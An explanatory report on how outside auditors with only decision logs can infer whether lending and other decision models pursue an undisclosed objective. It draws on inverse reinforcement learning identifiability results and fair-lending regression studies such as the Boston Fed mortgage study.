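# Detecting a deployed model's undisclosed objective from decision records alone

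## What a records-only auditor has and is looking for

Lenders, insurers, employers and online shops use statistical models to decide whom to approve, what to charge and whom to rank first. The builder of such a model chooses a quantity for it to maximise. A lender might choose expected profit from repayment, and if it says so publicly, that is its declared objective. The model may in fact maximise something else, wholly or partly, which is an undisclosed objective if the operator has not revealed it. Regulators, journalists and researchers who suspect one often cannot query the model or see its code, weights or training data. They may have only a log of past cases, and an outsider in that position is a records-only auditor.

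Suppose a lender gains 1 on each loan that is repaid and loses 4 on each loan that is not. Its model estimates p, the probability that an applicant will repay, from income, debts and payment history. The expected profit from approving an applicant is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, which is zero at p = 0.8. A lender whose only objective is profit therefore approves applicants at 0.8 or above and refuses the rest.

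Now suppose that residents of one district, Eastside, suspect that the lender wants fewer customers there, and that they are right. The model subtracts 0.5 from the value of every Eastside loan, so it approves one only if 5p − 4.5 is at least zero. This raises the cut-off for p from 0.8 to 0.9. The model therefore rejects Eastside applicants with p between 0.8 and 0.9 who would have been approved under the declared objective.

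### Rule, effect, objective and intent

An accusation against this lender could concern the model's rule, its effect, its objective or the lender's intent. The rule is which inputs lead to which decisions, here a cut-off of 0.9 in Eastside and 0.8 elsewhere. The effect is who gains or loses, for instance an approval rate of 54% in Eastside against 60% elsewhere. The objective is the quantity the model maximises, here profit minus 0.5 per Eastside loan. The intent is what people at the lender had in mind, which could be dislike of the residents, an instruction to cut exposure in the east of the city, or nothing if the penalty was included by mistake.

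If the records include the district, an auditor can establish the effect by counting. To establish the rule, the auditor also needs the inputs that the model used. Even knowing the rule exactly may not reveal the objective. A second lender might subtract nothing but lose 9 instead of 4 on an Eastside default, perhaps because the property securing its loans resells badly there. It breaks even where p = 9(1 − p), which again gives p = 0.9. The two lenders turn down the same people, but the first has an undisclosed wish to avoid the district, while the second is accounting for larger losses on defaults. More decisions of the same kind would never distinguish the two objectives, though a figure for losses on Eastside defaults would. The objective is therefore not identifiable from the decisions, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not single it out. This problem is not limited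 to this example.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a "screener", which scores applicants, from a "trainer", which builds the screener from data to maximise some objective. Decision records come from the screener, so the auditor has to infer the trainer's objective indirectly. A gap between groups could arise because the screener uses a trait such as sex directly, because the chosen objective disadvantages a group, because of the available inputs, or because training went badly and the screener fails to maximise its objective. The groups may also have differed on average before the lender was involved.

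Intent is harder still. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people lie about their motives and may not know them. They are more optimistic about algorithms, because an investigator can look up an algorithm's objective function but not a manager's reasons. This optimism depends on requiring operators to store the training data and design choices and open them to examination. They warn that without such safeguards, which the records-only auditor lacks, detecting discrimination could become harder than it already is.

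Even a known objective may not reveal what its designers intended. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, recount that around 2017 one of the objective functions behind Facebook's News Feed gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". Facebook chose this weighting but did not intend its effect, the spread of emotional and often low-quality posts. Facebook detected the problem in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

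An auditor counting a model's effect has more than one effect to choose from, and the choice can change the conclusion. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to have been labelled high-risk than white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score went with about the same reoffending rate in each group. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the dispute to show that auditors can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data when nobody has specified the criterion beforehand.

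### What a decision record contains

A decision record logs what the operator knew about one person or item, what it decided, and sometimes what happened afterwards. A record from the example lender might include an income of 38,000, debts of 6,000, two missed payments, an Eastside address and a refusal. It would probably not include the model's estimate of p, the number the auditor would most like to have. It would not include a repayment outcome either, because the lender never made the loan.

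Other gaps depend on who compiled the log. The records may omit inputs that the model used, and an auditor without a list of those inputs cannot tell. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, mention a suspicion that this happened with the dataset behind ProPublica's COMPAS investigation. Values may be missing more often for a disadvantaged group than for others. A log may also mix the model's decisions with cases where an employee overrode it, or combine decisions from several versions of the model.

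The protected characteristic (a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids operators to base certain decisions) is often absent too. This can limit the yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. Under its rules, auditors must use historical data where enough exists and compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but they may not infer a trait that a candidate did not report. Cen and Alur observe that such candidates drop out of that part of the analysis, which can shrink a large log to a sample too small for a statistically significant result.

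### Levels of access

Zaccour and colleagues sort outside audits by the data the auditor receives, and give real cases for each level. An auditor with access above these levels can query the model or inspect its internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls these black-box and white-box access. Grey-box access lies between the two and gives a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind an output. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and internal test results, which an auditor might have with or without the model itself.

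| Access | What the auditor holds | Who has had it |
|---|---|---|
| Group totals only | Counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each group | The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, on a childcare-allowance fraud model (2021) |
| Individual records with decisions | One row per person, with the model's output and usually the later outcome | ProPublica, on COMPAS (2016) |
| Individual records without decisions | People's characteristics and outcomes, plus the type of model and its settings, from which to build a replica | La Quadrature du Net, on a French family-allowance fraud model (2023), in a comparable position |
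| Querying the model | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's own choosing | Lum and Isaac, on the policing tool PredPol (2016) |
| Seeing inside it | Weights, internal activations and the ability to retrain | Mostly the operator's own staff |

The records-only auditor falls in the top two rows. Group totals provide limited evidence, but they can still be useful. The Dutch institute had only totals when it compared past decisions across gender groups, and its analysis was used in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination. Individual records allow much more because the auditor can compare similar people. Records without decisions are of little use for finding an objective unless the auditor knows enough about the model to rebuild it, which a records-only auditor does not. In the French case, the non-profit La Quadrature du Net faced almost the reverse of the usual problem. It had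 the model's objective function but no labelled dataset and no way to query the model, so it rebuilt the model and ran invented typical cases through it.

Zaccour and colleagues treat stored outputs and fresh queries as one level of access, which makes sense for their task of measuring gaps between groups. But the difference matters a lot for inferring an objective. An auditor who can query the example lender's model can submit the same applicant twice, changing only the address, to see whether living in Eastside affects the decision. With records alone, the auditor can make this comparison only if the log happens to contain two applicants who match in everything but address. Some writers use "black box" for observing a system's inputs and outputs, and others use it for choosing the inputs, so the term doesn't make clear which kind of access an auditor has.

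Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor must at least be able to query the model for an audit to be informative. They argue this largely on the grounds that indirect evidence is weak, since the same training data or procedure can yield many models that behave differently. That objection doesn't apply to decision records, which come from the deployed model itself. But an auditor who has only records cannot choose the inputs, and so cannot see how the model would treat cases that have not come up. Their conclusion therefore seems too strong for an auditor looking for effects, as the Dutch case suggests, and about right for one looking for rules or objectives. Cen and Alur also concede that querying alone cannot reveal what the developers intended, and neither can records.

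### What an undisclosed objective might be

Most suspicions that lead to audits are of three types. One is that a group is being avoided, as with the Eastside penalty. Avoidance can happen before the decision. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, gives the example of lenders that choose not to open branches in Black communities or market to them. People who never hear of a loan don't apply for it, so they don't appear in the lender's log.

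Another type of undisclosed objective is extracting more money from some people than from others. Suppose the example lender advertises one price but charges more to applicants who seem unlikely to compare offers, so that a repaid loan from them brings in 1.5 instead of 1. If the higher price does not change their chance of repaying, the lender now breaks even at p = 4/5.5, or about 0.73. It approves people between 0.73 and 0.8 whom it would refuse at the advertised price. The lender would look generous to an auditor who checked only approvals, and the auditor would need to check prices to find the problem. Rouzer alleges something like this of lenders that target women with subprime loans, which are costly loans for borrowers with weak credit, and reports that Black women are 256% more likely than white men to receive one. That figure describes an effect and does not establish the lenders'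 objective. Rouzer reports no adjustment for credit history alongside it, so ordinary pricing for risk could account for part of it.

The remaining type is favouring the operator's own interests over those of the user the system is supposed to serve. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, cite SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system, which put competitors' flights on the second page of results. They also show that the evidence an auditor needs depends on what the operator has declared. If a flight-search site declares that it lists the cheapest flights first, one pair of results with the more expensive flight on top proves a breach. If the site promises only "relevance", the auditor has no definite rule to check and must collect many rankings and look for whatever best explains them. The example lender is closer to the second case,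 because "We maximise expected profit" implies a cut-off on p, and the records don't include p.

### The statistical terms

Since single records rarely prove anything against such a lender, most of the evidence is statistical. A regression is a formula, fitted to the records, that predicts the decision from the recorded inputs. Each input's coefficient is the difference in the predicted decision that goes with a one-unit difference in that input when the other recorded inputs stay the same. If the formula includes income, debts and an Eastside address, a coefficient of −0.06 on the address means that Eastside applicants have an approval rate six percentage points lower than other applicants with the same income and debts. An input missing from the log can produce the same −0.06.

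Chance can also produce a gap in approval rates. A result is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Suppose the raw approval rates are 54% and 60%, with 500 applicants from each area. If the lender treated both areas alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 5.5% of the time, so the result narrowly misses significance. With 2,000 applicants from each area, this would happen in roughly one of every 8,000 audits.

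Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists. If the true gap is six points, an audit with 500 applicants per area detects it a little less than half the time, and one with 2,000 detects it about 97% of the time. Finding nothing in the smaller audit is therefore weak evidence that there is no gap. Zaccour and colleagues also describe a worse error, the "reverse" error, in which the auditor reports a bias against the wrong group. This occurred in their simulations with small samples.

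In an audit for undisclosed objectives, a false positive is a finding of such an objective where none exists. (In the COMPAS dispute, the term refers to a person whom the tool wrongly marked as likely to reoffend.) Larger samples reduce the false positives caused by chance, but they don't prevent a false finding against the lender that loses 9 on an Eastside default. That lender's gap is real, so it becomes more statistically significant with every record, even though the lender has no undisclosed objective.

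Someone must also decide what to presume when the evidence is inconclusive. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier version of their paper, compare this choice to the burden of proof in law. If the operator is presumed compliant, the auditor must gather enough evidence to overturn that presumption, and the operator gains nothing by handing over data. Presuming noncompliance gives the operator a reason to share its data.

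### The legal terms

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating otherwise similar people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. Proof of disparate impact can therefore start from the effect of a decision, while proof of disparate treatment depends on the reason for it. The distinction is less clear when a model uses a proxy, a variable that stands in for another it is correlated with. If most Eastside residents are Black, a penalty on Eastside addresses works much like a penalty for being Black, even though the model does not include race.

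The law on such a penalty changed in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US financial regulator, had long allowed disparate-impact claims in its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April and in force since July, states that the Act does not recognise them. Neutral criteria are still unlawful if they function as proxies designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. The rule does not amend the housing and employment statutes under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims.

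The CFPB's new reading of the Act makes work harder for a records-only auditor of credit decisions. Under this reading, an unexplained six-point gap in Eastside is not by itself a violation, and the auditor has to show that the lender deliberately chose the district as a stand-in for race. Decision records are weakest as evidence of intent. The change may not last, since the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to stop it on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer reports.

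## Why many objectives fit the same decisions

An auditor who has only decision records must work backwards from a model's decisions to its objective. Engineers and economists studied this inverse problem long before anyone audited an algorithm. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to 1964, when the control theorist Kalman asked whether an optimal controller's behaviour reveals the costs it minimises. In the 1970s economists tried to recover people's utility functions from their choices.

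Machine-learning researchers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning. A state is the situation the decision-maker faces, an action is what it does there, and a policy is the rule that assigns actions to states. The reward function, the formal version of an objective, gives a number to each state or action. If decisions affect later situations, the dynamics and the discount factor also matter. The dynamics are the chances of moving from one state to another after each action, and the discount factor sets how much less a reward counts if it arrives one period later.

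For the example lender, the state is an application and the actions are approval and refusal. The policy is the cut-off at p = 0.8. The reward is 5p − 4 for approving and 0 for refusing.

### Two lenders with the same log

That lender is lender A. Lender B declares the same objective, but it loses 9 on a default instead of 4 and secretly earns late fees. If a customer pays late with probability q, the expected fees are 5q, and B approves when p − 9(1 − p) + 5q is at least 0.

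Suppose that q equals 1 − p for every applicant. B's formula then becomes p − 9(1 − p) + 5(1 − p), which simplifies to 5p − 4, the same as A's formula. Both lenders have a cut-off of 0.8 and agree on every applicant, so an auditor could not tell which one profits from late payment, even with ten million records from each.

### What a decision rules out

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, the condition is that for every action a,

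(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix. The matrices P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the policy collects from each state onwards. The inequality therefore requires that switching to another action for one step never increases this total.

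For one-off loans the condition is much simpler. If refusing is worth 0, the auditor can infer that approving each accepted applicant was worth at least 0, and that approving each refused applicant would have been worth at most 0. A million records give a million inequalities and no equations. Infinitely many reward functions satisfy all of them, including 5p − 4, its cube, and a function that assigns +1 to everyone above the cut-off and −1 to everyone below it.

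Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This is reasonable for a robot learning a task from demonstrations, because it needs some reward to work with, but the chosen reward is poor evidence against a lender. The rule selects it by convention and gives no reason to exclude the other rewards that fit the same decisions.

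Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three causes of the problem:

- **Constant rewards.** If every outcome is worth the same, every policy is optimal, including the observed one.
- **Rescaling.** Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no decision. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce the same behaviour as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
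- **Too little variation.** Two different rewards may recommend the same actions in all the situations observed, though they would diverge elsewhere.

Constant rewards and rescaling need not trouble an auditor. Measuring profit in pennies instead of dollars doesn't change a lender's objective, and a lender indifferent to every outcome would be unlikely to have paid for a model. Lack of variation, however, does protect lender B. Amin and Singh illustrate this problem with an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on one of the shortest paths. Moving the walls can distinguish the two explanations. In one altered maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which shows that y has value and roughly how much.

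### Whether the data can answer the question

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as a function f from reward functions to behaviour. If the true reward function is R, the auditor observes only f(R), so even unlimited data can exclude only reward functions R′ for which f(R′) differs from f(R). When q equals 1 − p, lenders A and B have different reward functions but the same f, so the data cannot distinguish them.

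The framework also shows which questions about the reward an auditor can answer. Let g be the answer to such a question. The data can settle it if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. The log can show whether the lender would approve someone with p = 0.85, since A and B agree on this, but no analysis of the log can show whether the lender profits from late payment. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the data itself, so two lenders with identical logs will also have identical regression coefficients.

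They also catalogue the changes to a reward that leave behaviour unchanged. One is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each move. For example, ignoring discounting, a credit-card issuer might credit itself 10 points when a customer starts carrying a balance and deduct 10 when the customer pays it off. Over a whole history the additions cancel, leaving only −Φ(starting state), which no decision can alter. An auditor therefore can't tell from behaviour whether the issuer values the balance itself or the interest it will later bring.

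Another change moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average the same. Approving an applicant with p = 0.9 is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 to lender A. It would also be worth 0.5 to a lender that gained nothing from repayment and 5 from default, perhaps by seizing a valuable house. Both approve this applicant, though the second makes its money when the borrower fails. (To match A on every applicant, its payoffs would have to differ from one applicant to the next.)

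How much else stays hidden depends on how strictly the operator follows its objective, and an inconsistent loan officer can reveal more than a consistent model. Boltzmann rationality, a common model of imperfect choice, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × its value), where β sets how consistent the choices are. With β = 1, a lender would approve an applicant worth −0.1 about 48% of the time and one worth −1 about 27% of the time, so approval rates reveal the size of the values as well as their sign. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping and redistribution are then the only ambiguities left, provided the auditor knows β. A model with a fixed cut-off always takes the best action, so its decisions stay the same under any change to the objective that keeps the best action best, such as cubing the formula.

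Cao and colleagues count how much of the reward remains unknown in a similar case of noisy choice. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, and the policy fixes n(k − 1) of them, leaving n free. With two actions, approve and refuse, half of the numbers are free. Economists reached related results for dynamic discrete choice, their version of the problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) alongside Cao and colleagues, and states that the shaping ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is".

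### When the auditor misunderstands how the operator decides

These results assume that the auditor knows f, the process that turns an objective into decisions. In practice the auditor has to guess it. Suppose lender A's model underestimates p by 0.1 for every Eastside applicant because its training data from there was poor. A wants only profit, but it refuses Eastside applicants whose true p is below 0.9. An auditor who assumes that A's estimates are accurate will calculate that A turns down loans worth up to 5 × 0.9 − 4 = 0.5. The auditor will then wrongly conclude that A subtracts 0.5 from the value of every Eastside loan, which is the undisclosed penalty that the lender in the original Eastside example applied.

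Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far the assumed decision process can differ from the real one before the inferred reward is wrong. An auditor who assumes perfect optimisation has no protection against any error in that assumption. The Boltzmann model is somewhat more robust, because an auditor can use the wrong β and still recover how the operator ranks its possible policies.

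Skalse and Abate measure the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and show that under every standard model, an arbitrarily small mistake about the dynamics or the discount factor rules out any guarantee of an error below 0.5. Suppose a lender declines to extend a credit line that would cost 10 now and return 10.5 in a year. If the lender's discount factor is 0.94, the return is worth 9.87 today and declining is the profitable choice. An auditor who assumes 0.96 values the return at 10.08, so the loan looks profitable and the auditor needs a hidden motive to explain the refusal.

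These worst-case results show that a badly wrong reward can fit the observed behaviour, but not how often an auditor would arrive at one. The discount factor makes no difference where the operator's decisions don't affect which cases it faces next, as with unrelated loan applications. It matters much more for credit limits or for prices offered to returning customers. For one-off approvals, the bigger risks are probably misjudging the lender's estimates, as in Eastside, and misjudging its options. For example, a lender that has run out of money to lend will refuse people it would like to approve. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work in which mistakes about the available options were sometimes catastrophic for the inference. They also cite experiments in which the inferred reward improved as the assumed process came closer to the true one, so knowing more about how an operator works does help.

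### Why simplicity does not separate goals from mistakes

An auditor can't settle the Eastside case by preferring the simpler explanation, according to the argument Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an observer who knows a person's policy completely and wants to split it into a reward and a "planner", which is the procedure, including any biases, that turns the reward into behaviour. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy.

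The natural reply is that such a planner is contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and planner together. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy it has to reproduce, and several absurd explanations are barely longer. For lender A they would be these:

- It has no objective and just follows its rule.
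- It values following the rule for its own sake.
- It dislikes following the rule and always does what it dislikes most.

Reversing the sign of both the objective and the way the model pursues it also adds almost nothing to the length of the description. A lender that seeks profit competently takes about as long to describe as one that seeks losses but always picks the wrong action.

The proofs hold only for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with qualitative arguments about human psychology. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these. Some of these assumptions are easy to defend for a commercial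 model, such as the assumption that a company that trained and tested a lending model was presumably trying not to lose money.

But that assumption doesn't settle the Eastside case, because "profit, with p underestimated by 0.1" and "profit minus 0.5 per loan, with accurate estimates" are both believable and about equally simple, and they lead to the same decisions. More technical assumptions have the same weakness. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the candidates with priors on the reward's sparsity and rank, which favour rewards with a simple structure. An auditor who used such a prior against a lender would need something other than the log to justify it.

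### How variation narrows the candidates

Lender B escapes detection only while q equals 1 − p. If q varies independently of p, the two lenders' decisions can differ. Freelancers with irregular income, for example, might often pay late but nearly always repay. B approves an applicant when 10p − 9 + 5q is at least 0, so at p = 0.78 it approves anyone whose q is at least 0.24. A rejects everyone at p = 0.78, since 5 × 0.78 − 4 = −0.1. B also rejects some safe applicants whom A approves, because they would pay too punctually to earn it enough in fees.

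| p | q | Value to A | Value to B | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.22 | −0.10 | −0.10 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.30 | Refuses | Approves |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Approves | Approves |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.25 | Approves | Refuses |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Approves | Approves |

Amin and Singh show how much an observer can learn by controlling how the environment varies. Their observer can set the dynamics freely and watch the same agent in each new environment. The observer first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, until only the best state and the worst remain. With 1,000 states, finding the best takes about ten rounds. For every other state, the observer then offers a choice between that state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. This recovers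 the whole reward up to scale and shift. For d states and an accuracy of ε, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε).

Other simulations used 10-by-10 mazes, where the observer could only move walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many configurations tried got some square's reward wrong by more than 5 on average.

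An auditor who has only decision records can't change the model's environment, though researchers who plant an objective in a model and then intervene on its inputs come closer to doing so. Cao and colleagues' result is more useful to the auditor because their observer doesn't choose the environments. They consider two agents with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors, and prove that the two policies together identify the reward up to a constant, provided the environments differ enough for the agents' actions to have suitably varied consequences. This works because a single policy reflects a mixture of immediate rewards and the value of future states, and changing the dynamics or the discount factor changes the mixture.

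For lending, a new law might provide the second environment. Suppose q equals 1 − p again, so that A and B have identical logs, and a regulator then caps late fees, reducing their value from 5q to 2q. B's value falls to p − 9(1 − p) + 2(1 − p), or 8p − 7, and its cut-off rises from 0.8 to 0.875, while A's stays at 0.8. Comparing records from before and after the cap would distinguish the two lenders, which the earlier records alone could not do, however many there were.

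However, the theorem requires the objective to stay the same across the change, and an operator may retrain its model for a new objective when the law changes. The proof also assumes that choices are noisy and that the auditor knows the amount of noise, the dynamics and the discount factors. If the model uses fixed cut-offs instead, a second environment adds inequalities but may still leave many candidate objectives. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are too alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

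Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine data from several imperfect decision-makers. Adding another decision-maker never enlarges the set of rewards that fit them all, and the paper gives the exact condition under which the set shrinks. An auditor might apply this to several lenders that use one vendor's model, but the method needs a stated bound on how far each lender falls short of optimal, which an outsider would struggle to supply. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) finds that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave a reward ambiguous enough to fail in another. An auditor may therefore learn more from a month of records from a new market than from another year of records from the old one.

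The same ambiguity limits predictions. An auditor who fitted A's formula to B's log before the fee cap would reproduce every past decision but mispredict B's response to the cap. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a reward can depend on the outcome as well as the action, a reward learned under some dynamics may be almost unconstrained wherever the dynamics change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, describes a 2022 proof that sufficiently independent dynamics across environments guarantee transfer, even when the reward is not fully identified.

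### Testing named objectives where they disagree

An auditor who has only decision records will rarely have enough variation in them to infer an objective from scratch, but can more realistically test between named objectives that predict different decisions. The auditor writes the declared objective and a suspected one as formulas, calculates the decision each predicts for every applicant in the log, and sets aside the cases where they agree. For A and B, this removes everyone with p = 0.95, however many there are. Out of 100,000 applications, perhaps 400 have a p just below 0.8 and a q high enough for B to predict approval. If the lender approved 340 of them, that is strong evidence against A's formula, and B's fits much better.

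The log contains neither p nor q, so the auditor has to estimate both. Errors in those estimates will put some applicants on the wrong side of a cut-off, so a few approvals where A predicts none are weak evidence against A. Naming the rival objectives before looking at the decisions also matters, because there are infinitely many objectives and someone who searches afterwards will always find an incriminating one that fits. Studies that estimate implied welfare weights (how much a rule values benefits to different people) also start by restricting the objectives they consider.

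Ruling out the declared objective doesn't establish the suspected one. A lender might approve irregular earners because of late fees, because they tend to come back for further loans, or because it runs a programme for the self-employed. The auditor should therefore list the innocent explanations from the start, along with what each predicts. The higher cut-off in Eastside has at least three possible explanations: a hidden penalty, larger losses on default, and underestimated repayment. Figures on default losses would test the second. To separate the other two, the auditor could check the cut-off after the lender retrained its model on Eastside loans that had performed well. It should fall towards 0.8 if the lender had merely underestimated repayment, whereas a penalty of 0.5 would keep it at 0.9. If the log covers no such period, the auditor should report that these two explanations fit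 equally well.

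## Regressions on lending decisions

Most fair-lending investigations don't write out rival objectives and test between them. They ask the narrower question of whether a lender denied members of one group more often than similar members of another, and they answer it with a regression. The analyst models the chance of denial as a function of the risk factors that a lender may legitimately use, adds a variable for group membership, and reads that variable's coefficient. In the simplest form,

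chance of denial = a + b₁ × debt ratio + b₂ × credit score + … + c × group,

where group is 1 for a Black applicant, say, and 0 for a white one. A c of 0.02 is a gap of two percentage points. Many studies use a logit regression instead, which puts the logarithm of the odds of denial on the left so that no predicted chance falls outside 0 to 1. A logit coefficient of 0.68 means that the odds of denial are about twice as high, since e^0.68 is 1.97.

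The coefficient c is evidence about the lender's decision rule, but only indirect evidence about the lender's objective. A lender that cares only about profit has no reason to treat two equally profitable applicants differently, so c should be zero if the regression includes everything that bears on profit. Most disputes over these studies are about whether the regression leaves out something that bears on profit.

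### What HMDA data contain

The standard source is HMDA data, the records of mortgage applications that US lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975. At first lenders reported only the loans they made and where the properties were. Amendments in 1989 added applications, including denied ones, along with each applicant's race, sex and income. Income was then the only financial information about the applicant. Since 2018 all but the smaller lenders have also had to report the credit score, the debt-to-income ratio, the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value) and the result of any automated underwriting software they used.

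Regulators and some government researchers can see all of these fields, but the public can't. The CFPB's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019) explains that the public file omits the credit score, the software's result, the property's address and the dates of application and decision, to protect applicants' privacy. The CFPB's *Using MLAR Data* lists 27 fields that are removed and six that are made less precise. Loan amounts and property values appear only as the midpoint of a $10,000 band, and the debt-to-income ratio is exact only from 36% to just under 50%. An outside auditor therefore knows how large a loan was relative to the property's value, but not the borrower's credit score.

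### The Boston Fed study

The first file of lending decisions to include applicants' race, covering 1990, came out in October 1991. It showed that lenders had denied Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants, and that in Boston they had denied high-income minority applicants more often than low-income white ones. Lenders replied that the file lacked credit histories, loan-to-value ratios and other factors they considered, and that these would explain the gap. To test this, Munnell, Browne and colleagues collected the missing variables for *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1992).

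The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, where the authors worked, asked 131 lenders for 38 more pieces of information on each application. It chose the 38 items after talking to lenders, underwriters and others who knew the process. The request covered every Black and Hispanic applicant at those lenders and a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. After exclusions, the sample had 3,062 applications, 722 of them from Black or Hispanic applicants. Lenders had denied 28.1% of the applications from Black and Hispanic applicants and 10.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 2.7 to 1.

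The lenders were largely right about the missing variables. Minority applicants had weaker credit histories on average, heavier debts and smaller down payments, and controlling for these and other factors reduced the ratio of minority to white denial rates to about 1.6 to 1. Minority applicants with the same characteristics as the white applicants would have been denied 17% of the time, compared with 11% for the white applicants. The logit coefficient on race was 0.68.

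Munnell and colleagues found that minority applicants with unblemished credentials had a 97% chance of approval, so lenders were not refusing minority applicants across the board. But more than 80% of all applicants had some blemish, and lenders, who had wide discretion over which blemishes to overlook, seemed more willing to overlook them for white applicants. The remaining gap appeared both at the few large lenders that received half the minority applications and at the many small ones. To test whether minority applicants were choosing tougher lenders, Munnell and colleagues added a measure of each lender's toughness, estimated from white applicants alone. It made almost no difference to the result.

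### The critics and the replies

Critics attacked the study's variables, data and methods. Browne and Tootell, who co-wrote the study, answered them in the *New England Economic Review* in 1995. Their re-estimates start from a slightly different equation, in which the coefficient on race is 0.62.

Several critics said the study had left out variables such as the cash an applicant had available for closing and any gift towards the down payment. The researchers had collected liquid assets, net wealth and whether the applicant received a gift or grant. None had a statistically significant effect, and including them did not change the effect of race. The survey had also asked lenders whether each applicant's credit history met their own guidelines. Adding the answer lowered the race coefficient from 0.62 to 0.47, which was still significant. Browne and Tootell argue that this variable doesn't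 belong in the regression. Lenders already knew whether they had denied the loan when they answered, and their answers varied with the loan-to-value ratio, which has nothing to do with credit history. The answers may therefore partly reflect the denials that the regression is meant to explain.

Two economists, Liebowitz and Horne, were mainly responsible for the claim that the data contained errors. Liebowitz counted as an error any application for a loan above 80% of the property's value if the applicant had not sought mortgage insurance, because the companies that buy mortgages generally require it. But lenders had denied 40% of these applications and kept another 40% as loans on their own books, where that requirement did not apply. Excluding applications with extreme values left the race coefficient at 0.62. Horne's corrections lowered it only to 0.55.

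Critics also objected to the model's specification. Yezer, Phillips and Trost argued that a mortgage application is a negotiation in which an applicant who expects a refusal may offer a larger down payment, so the loan-to-value ratio is partly a result of the decision it is supposed to explain. Browne and Tootell doubted that many buyers had the money for a larger down payment, since the median household that had recently bought a home held only about $1,000 in liquid assets. They also tested how much this could matter by fixing the effect of the loan-to-value ratio at half its estimated size and then at 40% above the estimate. The race coefficient stayed between 0.62 and 0.70.

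Liebowitz made the race effect disappear by splitting the sample and then removing six influential applications. All six were among the only 14 minority rejections left after the split. Browne and Tootell say of a similar exercise that the most influential cases are well-qualified minority applicants whom lenders rejected, so deleting them removes the most likely victims of discrimination.

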